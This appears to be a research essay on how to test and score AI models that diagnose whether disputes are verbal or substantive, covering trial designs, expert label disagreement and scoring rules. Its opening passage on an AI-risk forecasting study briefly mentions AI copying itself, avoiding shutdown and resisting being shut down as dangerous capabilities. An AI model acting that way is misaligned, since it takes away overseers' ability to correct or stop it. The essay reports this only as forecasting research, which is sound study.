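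The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them gave policy responses to AI as the reason. The best shared crux was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

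The two groups understood each other much better than they agreed. In a final survey, each group's account of the other side's best arguments mostly matched what that side had written. However, the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out that group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also said that the other side misunderstood them. The comparison was between groups, so it doesn't show whether any one person could have predicted a particular opponent's views.

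The study tested four explanations for the disagreement, but not whether the groups used words differently, so it doesn't estimate how much of it came from definitions. Still, there is good evidence that the main dispute was substantive. Everyone used the same definition of an existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' medians were 1% and 32%. The gap was at least as wide under this very different definition, so the dispute wasn't over whether an outcome with a few survivors counts as an existential catastrophe.

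Looser wording could have hidden much of this disagreement. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the groups had only discussed whether the risk was "high", they might have seemed to agree even though their estimates were 20 percentage points apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, even with shared definitions, the groups may have imagined different events when they read a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" A concerned person might think of an AI defying a powerful government, and a sceptic of something harmless that technically qualifies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists as an open question how much the results would have changed with better definitions.

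In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to sort arguments from a podcast about AI. The models divided the points of conflict into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On extinction and jobs, guests differed mainly about forecasts and causes. Definitions mattered noticeably more in the debate about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection. Speakers often left their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer 40% of them, compared with only 9% of the factual claims.

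These labels are hard to assign, as one comparison shows. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, points to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't contest the measurements, but questions whether a bond with an artificial partner is the good they are meant to measure. The models classified this as a difference in values. It could also be a metalinguistic negotiation over what "connection" should mean, and nobody asked Kuyda or Huberman which it was. Because the method analyses speakers who may never have met, it can help an audience follow a debate but can't show whether the debaters would accept the diagnosis.

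### A trial that would isolate the skill

None of these studies shows whether a model's diagnosis of a verbal dispute helps the people having it. A trial could test this with pairs like Rosa and Emil, whose survey answers show that they call people adults from 16 and 18, and who are arguing about the 17-year-old burglar. After ten minutes, the researchers would assign the pair at random to one of three groups:

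| Group | What Rosa and Emil receive |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The model's own account, ideally that both think the burglar was 17, but Rosa counts people as adults from 16 and Emil from 18 |
| Placebo | A clarification of the same length and tone that is true but irrelevant, such as that both use "burglar" for someone who breaks in to steal |
| No text | The same amount of extra time to talk |

The placebo matters because any calm paragraph from a neutral party may make an argument less heated. If the placebo works as well as the diagnosis, the model's skill at diagnosis did not contribute to the effect.

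Half of the pairs should have a substantive dispute, so that a model can't do well by calling every dispute verbal. For these pairs, the researchers could tell Rosa that the burglar was 19 and Emil that he was 15, and explain the deception at the end.

A week later, the researchers would ask each person what the other believes. Rosa, for example, would predict how old Emil thinks the burglar was and which of 20 new people, described only by age, he would call adults. The researchers would compare her predictions with Emil's own answers. If Rosa and Emil agree on 15 of the 20 cases, Rosa can get 75% right by assuming that Emil thinks as she does. To correct for this, the researchers should calculate her accuracy separately for the cases where she and Emil agree and the cases where they differ, and average the two. She would then score 50% if she assumed that Emil always agrees with her, or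 that he never does.

Researchers should also ask whether Rosa and Emil still think they disagree, and whether either has changed their mind about the burglar's age. A good diagnosis should improve the predictions whether the dispute is verbal or substantive. If it is verbal, the apparent disagreement about the burglar should also disappear, while beliefs about the facts stay the same. If it is substantive, the disagreement may remain.

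Such a trial would need to be much larger than the study of 18 meetings. Suppose both people can correctly say what they disagree about in 40% of the placebo pairs and 60% of the diagnosis pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 97 pairs in each group, or twice as many to test verbal and substantive disputes separately.

Rosa and Emil have no stake in the burglar, so a second trial should use people who were already arguing. Scientists are promising candidates because some already agree to design decisive tests with their opponents. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, report a case in which AI helped with this kind of collaboration. Researchers would have to interview each side privately to establish what it means and believes, and the model shouldn't see the answers.

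### When the diagnosis is wrong

A wrong diagnosis can do more harm in a group than on a test, because the other people in the room may want it to be true. Suppose Farid tells a residents' meeting that their building isn't safe because the fire door jams. The manager replies that the door opens normally and the building is safe. A model's diagnosis is that by "safe" Farid means safe from fire and the manager means safe from burglars. Both mean safe from fire, but it is late and the explanation sounds sensible, so Farid will seem to be quibbling over a word if he keeps objecting.

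If Farid gives in, the group is less divided, most people are satisfied, and Farid sounds more accepting. Several of the measures above would therefore record a success, even though the door may still jam.

The trial can look for this kind of harm directly. Before the discussion, each person would privately write down their most important objection. A week later, the researchers would ask whether they still held it and check whether they had gone on raising it. If Farid still believes that the door jams but has stopped saying so, the diagnosis has silenced him without resolving his objection. The researchers should report the number of such cases as a main result and compare it across all three groups, since people also stop raising objections because they are tired.

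Someone could also misuse a diagnosis on purpose. Lee and colleagues warn against using their method to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it "ethnocentric", and calling a disagreement "merely semantic" could suppress it in the same way. Liu and colleagues advise against letting an employer analyse conversations without the other participants' knowledge, use the results in performance reviews, or write questions designed to create disagreements. They recommend that everyone consent in advance and see the same results, and that a group treat a split as a reason to talk.

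The same rules would suit a tool that diagnoses verbal disputes, but each party should also be able to reject the diagnosis privately before the rest of the group sees it. Farid could then reply that he and the manager both mean fire, and the model could suggest that someone try the door.

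## Scoring a model when experts disagree about whether a dispute is verbal

Suppose ten philosophers read an argument about whether waterboarding is torture. Six call the dispute verbal and four don't. They disagree because they have different theories of what a verbal dispute is. A model that says "verbal" agrees with most of them, but it isn't obvious that it should score higher than a model that says "substantive".

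### What philosophers said in 2020

No survey seems to have asked philosophers which disputes are verbal. The closest evidence comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which covered 100 questions. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 philosophers completed it, 23% of those invited. Besides choosing from the listed answers, respondents could say that a question was too unclear to answer or that there was no fact of the matter.

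On the questions where *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists the replies "too unclear" and "no fact of the matter", few philosophers gave either one. When asked whether a person survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain, 5% of 1,016 respondents gave the first reply and 4% gave the second. The shares were 8% and 3% of 429 respondents for the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the person has to say how likely heads is.

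The survey's "other" category gives a much larger and more misleading figure. It contains 53% of the answers about Sleeping Beauty, mostly from people who were undecided. PhilPapers also groups "agnostic", "too unclear" and "no fact of the matter" as neutral answers when it measures how opinion has changed since 2009. That makes sense for tracking opinion, but someone who doesn't know the answer hasn't said that the question is verbal.

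Even the two narrower replies are only a proxy for "verbal". A philosopher might find the question about emulation too unclear because it doesn't say how the copying works. "No fact of the matter" can also describe a question that everyone understands in the same way. For example, there may be no fact about whether a man of borderline height is tall, even for two people with exactly the same concept of tallness.

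The proxy can also miss people who think a dispute is verbal. Someone may answer "death" to the question about emulation because of how she uses the word, and believe that those who answer "survival" use it differently. In *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers, Bourget and Chalmers, say that answers about whether gender is biological, psychological or social partly reflect definitions, and that this is common throughout the survey.

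The best evidence that experts would disagree about labels comes from the survey's question about ontology. Of 704 respondents, 39% favoured "heavyweight realism", roughly the view that questions about what exists have deep answers that don't depend on language. Another 28% favoured "deflationary realism", the view that the answers are shallower and depend partly on how people use words such as "exist". Hirsch's view that the dispute about tables is verbal is close to deflationary realism. Deflationary realists don't have to agree with him about tables, but a panel drawn from these respondents would probably split over whether that dispute is verbal.

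### Expert labels that change on review

Experts also disagree about much smaller questions of meaning, such as which dictionary sense of a word is the right one. The usual test of whether a model can choose the right sense has 4,917 items, and one team had already corrected its labels before Philippov and colleagues studied it. Philippov and colleagues had models flag the most doubtful labels, and three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 of them without seeing the old label or each other's choices. The researchers kept an item if at least two lexicographers chose the same sense.

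| Result of the review | Items |
|---|---|
| All three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
| At least two said they couldn't answer | 27 |
| No two agreed | 29 |

The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, so 96 of the 363 items kept their old label. One sentence was about talks that had gone on "for the past week". Under the old label, this meant seven days starting on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose any seven days.

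These figures don't show how many labels were wrong in the whole test, because they cover only labels that the models had flagged as suspicious. The lexicographers' screen also highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had identified as plausible, which may have influenced their choices. Still, the three professionals agreed on only a third of these hard cases, each about one word in one sentence, so a test designer should expect plenty of disagreement about whole disputes.

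Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, a large change given that the leading models are less than a point apart. It gained 190 items that the old labels had marked wrong and lost 5 that they had marked right. GPT-5.5 had helped choose the items for review, so the process favoured it, but Claude Fable 5, which did not help choose them, still gained 177 items and lost 17.

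A second look also changed many labels in *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025). Two annotators decided whether German texts used moral values to support a demand, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three experts then rechecked the test texts labelled "no" and changed 278 of them to "yes". They didn't recheck the "yes" labels in the same way, so this review could only change labels from "no" to "yes". A designer who rechecks an answer key should include some labels of each kind that nobody has questioned.

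### Keeping only the agreed cases

The safest option is to drop every dispute on which the experts disagree. The remaining labels are easy to defend, and this is a sensible way to measure over-diagnosis on clear cases. But the test has no hard cases left, so it can't show whether a model handles them well or even recognises them as hard.

Scoring only the items on which experts agree may also leave very few items. The lexicographers were unanimous on 34% of the items they reviewed. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, used data from the 2023 edition of LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements"), a competition in which research teams try to model how annotators differ. In its largest English dataset, five people judged whether each tweet was offensive, and all five agreed on only 42% of the tweets.

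Requiring unanimity also discards more clear disputes as the panel grows. Suppose each expert independently gives the obvious label to a clear dispute 95% of the time. Three experts will all give it 86% of the time, but ten will do so only 60% of the time. With ten experts, it is better to keep disputes on which at least nine agree.

### Following the majority

A majority vote keeps more disputes and corrects careless mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But experts who share a theory don't make mistakes independently. If two of the three follow Hirsch, the panel will call the dispute about tables verbal no matter how carefully all three read the transcript.

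A majority can also hide how close the vote was. The lexicographers could choose among several senses, so the researchers could remove any item on which no two lexicographers agreed. Three experts choosing only between "verbal" and "substantive" always produce a majority, so the same rule would never remove a contested dispute.

A 6–4 vote is also unstable. If 60% of all experts would call a dispute verbal, a new panel of ten would lack a majority for "verbal" 37% of the time. The model's score would depend on which experts the designer happened to ask.

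### Predicting the spread of opinion

Instead of reducing the vote to one label, a designer can ask the model how likely an expert is to call the dispute verbal. If a share *s* of the experts say "verbal" and the model's answer is *q*, the mean squared error is

*s*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *s*)*q*² = *s*(1 − *s*) + (*q* − *s*)²

The first term on the right comes from the experts' disagreement, and no model can reduce it. The second is the penalty for missing the true share. When six of ten experts say "verbal", the errors are:

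| Model's answer | Matches the majority? | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 0.5425 |
| 50% | Takes no side | 0.25 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.24 |
| 95% | Yes | 0.3625 |

A majority vote would give the same mark to the models that answer 60% and 95%. Under this method, the model that answers 95% scores worse because it treats a divided panel as nearly unanimous. But a model that answers 50% scores almost as well as the best one, and it could give that answer without reading the transcript. The test therefore needs many disputes on which experts agree, where an answer of 50% still has an error of 0.25 but a good model's error is close to zero.

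Predicting how much people will disagree seems hard. In *CoMeDi Shared Task* (Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues, 2025), research teams predicted how annotators had judged pairs of sentences containing the same word. The annotators used a scale from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings). In one pair, "arm" referred to a woman's arm in one sentence and an arm of the sea in the other. The sample judgements were 2, 3 and 2, which have a median of 2 and an average difference between two annotators of 0.67.

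The teams had to predict the annotators' median judgement of each pair and, in a separate task, rank the pairs by how much the annotators disagreed. The best team scored 0.66 on the first task and 0.23 on the second, averaged over seven languages. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is about what guessing would score. In English the same team scored 0.73 for the median but only 0.08 for disagreement, which is little better than guessing, and no other team did better on the English ranking.

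The systems are now old, and part of the difficulty came from the data. Some pairs had only two judgements, and two people often agree by chance. If 60% of experts would call a dispute verbal, two random experts will agree 52% of the time. If 90% would, they will agree 82% of the time. Two judgements are therefore weak evidence of whether a dispute is contested. Even if ten experts vote 6–4 that a dispute is verbal, the share of all experts who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

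Muscato and colleagues prompted four small open models to consider several perspectives before judging whether a text was hateful, offensive or abusive. This helped the models predict the majority label, but they still did poorly at predicting individual annotators' labels or the proportion of annotators who chose each label. These models are far behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence about how well a strong model would predict a panel of philosophers.

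### Predicting experts and being right

A model could predict a panel perfectly and still be wrong about the dispute. Suppose Mira and Tom argue about whether the firm made a profit, and six of ten experts call the dispute verbal because they conclude from the transcript that both believe revenue was 10 million. But the designer wrote the case so that Mira believes revenue was 12 million and Tom believes it was 7 million, which makes the dispute substantive. A model that uses the clue the six experts missed and puts the probability that the dispute is verbal at 5% gets the worst error in the table, 0.5425, although it is the only one that gives the right answer a probability near 100%. Something similar happened to GPT-5.5 on the 190 items where its answers were wrong by the old labels but the lexicographers later agreed with them.

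The reason the experts disagree also matters. A paper by Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini in *Proceedings of CoMeDi* (2025) repeats a list of four causes of disagreement among annotators: carelessness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. If experts split because the transcript doesn't say what Tom believes about revenue, the best response is to ask him. If they split because they hold different theories, the 60% only measures how popular a theory is on that panel. Replacing two panel members could change the figure to 40% without any change in Mira and Tom's dispute.

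Invented disputes can help because the designer knows the right label for each one. The designer could mix some into the set that the experts read and check how often the experts label them correctly. If they get nearly all of them right, there is more reason to trust their votes on real transcripts, at least for disputes of the same kind. A model that disagrees with them is more likely to be right if they mislabel many.

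### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods score answers without an answer key. In one version, people give an answer and predict what others will say. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of a group think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they expect 90% of the group to agree. The other 40% know it's Canberra, but they also know that Sydney is a common mistake, so they expect 70% to say Sydney. On average, the group predicts that 82% will say Sydney. Only 60% do, so Sydney is less popular than predicted and the method picks Canberra.

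This works because people who know the answer also know why others miss it. It could help when a few experts notice a clue in a transcript, such as a remark that shows what Tom believes about revenue. They would call the dispute substantive and predict that most of their colleagues would not.

The method is much less suitable when experts disagree because of their theories. Suppose 60% follow a theory that makes a dispute verbal and 40% follow one that doesn't, and both groups overestimate their support. The first group expects 80% of experts to say "verbal", and the second expects 40%. The average prediction is 64%, slightly more than the 60% who actually say "verbal", so the method picks "substantive", even though the smaller group knew nothing that the others didn't. This is a realistic worry, since Marti and colleagues found that people overestimate how many others share their judgements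 about animals and politicians.

Using several models in place of experts wouldn't solve the problem, because models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes and predict each other's mistakes well.

### Scoring against a stated theory

A test designer can avoid the experts' disagreement by telling the model which theory to use. For example, if lunch costs six euros but Ana believes it costs four and Ben believes it costs twelve, their dispute is merely verbal on Abreu Zavaleta's truthmaker account but substantive on Kocurek's. The designer can give the model this dispute twice, once with each account, and award the mark only if both labels are correct.

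This method measures whether a model can apply a definition. That is useful but narrower than diagnosing a dispute, because Ana and Ben won't name a theory when they ask a chatbot who is right. The method also works badly for accounts that require judgement to apply. For example, two experts who both accept Jenkins's definition could still disagree about whether an argument is about waterboarding or the word "torture".

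Letting the model choose its own theory would make the test too easy. It could call the dispute about tables verbal and cite Hirsch, or call it substantive and cite Hirsch's opponents, and either answer would be defensible. A designer who wants to allow this should at least require the model to choose a theory before seeing the disputes and keep to it.

### Scoring the parts that experts agree on

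Experts who disagree about the label may still agree about nearly everything else. If the argument about waterboarding is between the two lawyers drafting a ban, the ten experts might answer four questions like this:

| Question | Experts who say yes |
|---|---|
| Do the lawyers apply "torture" by different standards? | 10 |
| Do they agree about what the interrogators do and what the prisoner goes through? | 10 |
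| Do they still have to decide what the ban should cover? | 9 |
| Is their dispute verbal? | 6 |

The designer can score the model on the first three questions and report its answer to the fourth without scoring it. Correct answers to the first three give the lawyers most of what they need to know. If the model answers that the lawyers disagree about what the interrogators do, it is wrong on any theory.

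Results for word senses give this approach some support. When Philippov and colleagues merged fine-grained senses into coarser ones, lexicographers' agreement and models' accuracy rose under four different ways of merging. But merging can also hide a real mistake. If "verbal" and "partly verbal" were merged, a model that confused the two would be marked correct.

With some disputes, experts may disagree about the parts as well as the whole. In an argument about whether a mouse is conscious, one part would be whether anything remains in dispute once the parties stop using "conscious" and closely related words. Chalmers and Dennett would probably disagree about that. The designer should therefore check the experts' agreement on each part separately and drop the parts where it is low.

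A model could also get every part right and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example by telling the lawyers that they can stop arguing because they only mean different things by "torture". The test should therefore also ask what the parties should do next. Experts may well agree that the lawyers need to choose a standard even if they can't agree on whether the dispute is verbal.

### The outcome test

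Another way to avoid relying on experts is to clarify the disputed word and see whether the parties stop arguing. The dispute counts as verbal if they stop and substantive if they carry on. This is attractive because the label depends on the parties, who know best what they mean.

James tried something like this test on his camping party, and one or two of the campers kept arguing. If a dispute counts as verbal only when everyone stops arguing, even the squirrel dispute counts as substantive. Those campers may have had a real question about ordinary English, or they may just not have wanted to back down in front of their friends.

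People can continue a verbal dispute out of pride, or because they still have to decide something, like the teachers who have only one prize for the best student. They can also drop a substantive dispute out of politeness, tiredness or deference to whoever clarified the word. The two nurses might stop arguing about whether the patient is stable and still have different beliefs about the blood pressure.

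These errors could make the labels very poor. Suppose that 20 of 100 disputes are verbal, that 80% of those end after a clarification, and that 30% of the substantive ones end too. The test would then label 40 disputes verbal, 24 of them wrongly, and label 4 verbal disputes substantive. A model that diagnosed all 100 correctly would score only 72%. A model that was good at guessing who would give in could score higher, even though the test is meant to measure diagnosis.

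Asking each person in private should help. A researcher could ask Mira and Tom each whether the firm made a profit in Mira's sense, and then whether it did in Tom's, instead of watching whether they stop arguing. This is Kocurek's test with real people supplying the verdicts. Tom doesn't have to concede anything to Mira, and neither can end the dispute by changing the subject. Each must still understand the other's meaning, which they may think is wrong, so the researcher should first check that they can apply it to a few simple examples.

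The original outcome test may still be useful for groups of disputes. A researcher could first clarify the word for pairs like Rosa and Emil, whose disputes have known labels, and measure how often each kind ends. If a share *v* of the verbal disputes and a share *u* of the substantive ones end, and a share *e* of some new disputes end after the same treatment, the estimated share of verbal disputes among the new ones is

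(*e* − *u*) / (*v* − *u*)

With the figures above, this is (40% − 30%) / (80% − 30%), or 20%. That is correct even though more than half of the individual "verbal" labels were wrong. The estimate would be off if the new people were prouder or more polite than the first group. Strangers discussing a burglar have little reason to be stubborn, so the researcher should measure the two rates again among people who know each other and care about the answer.
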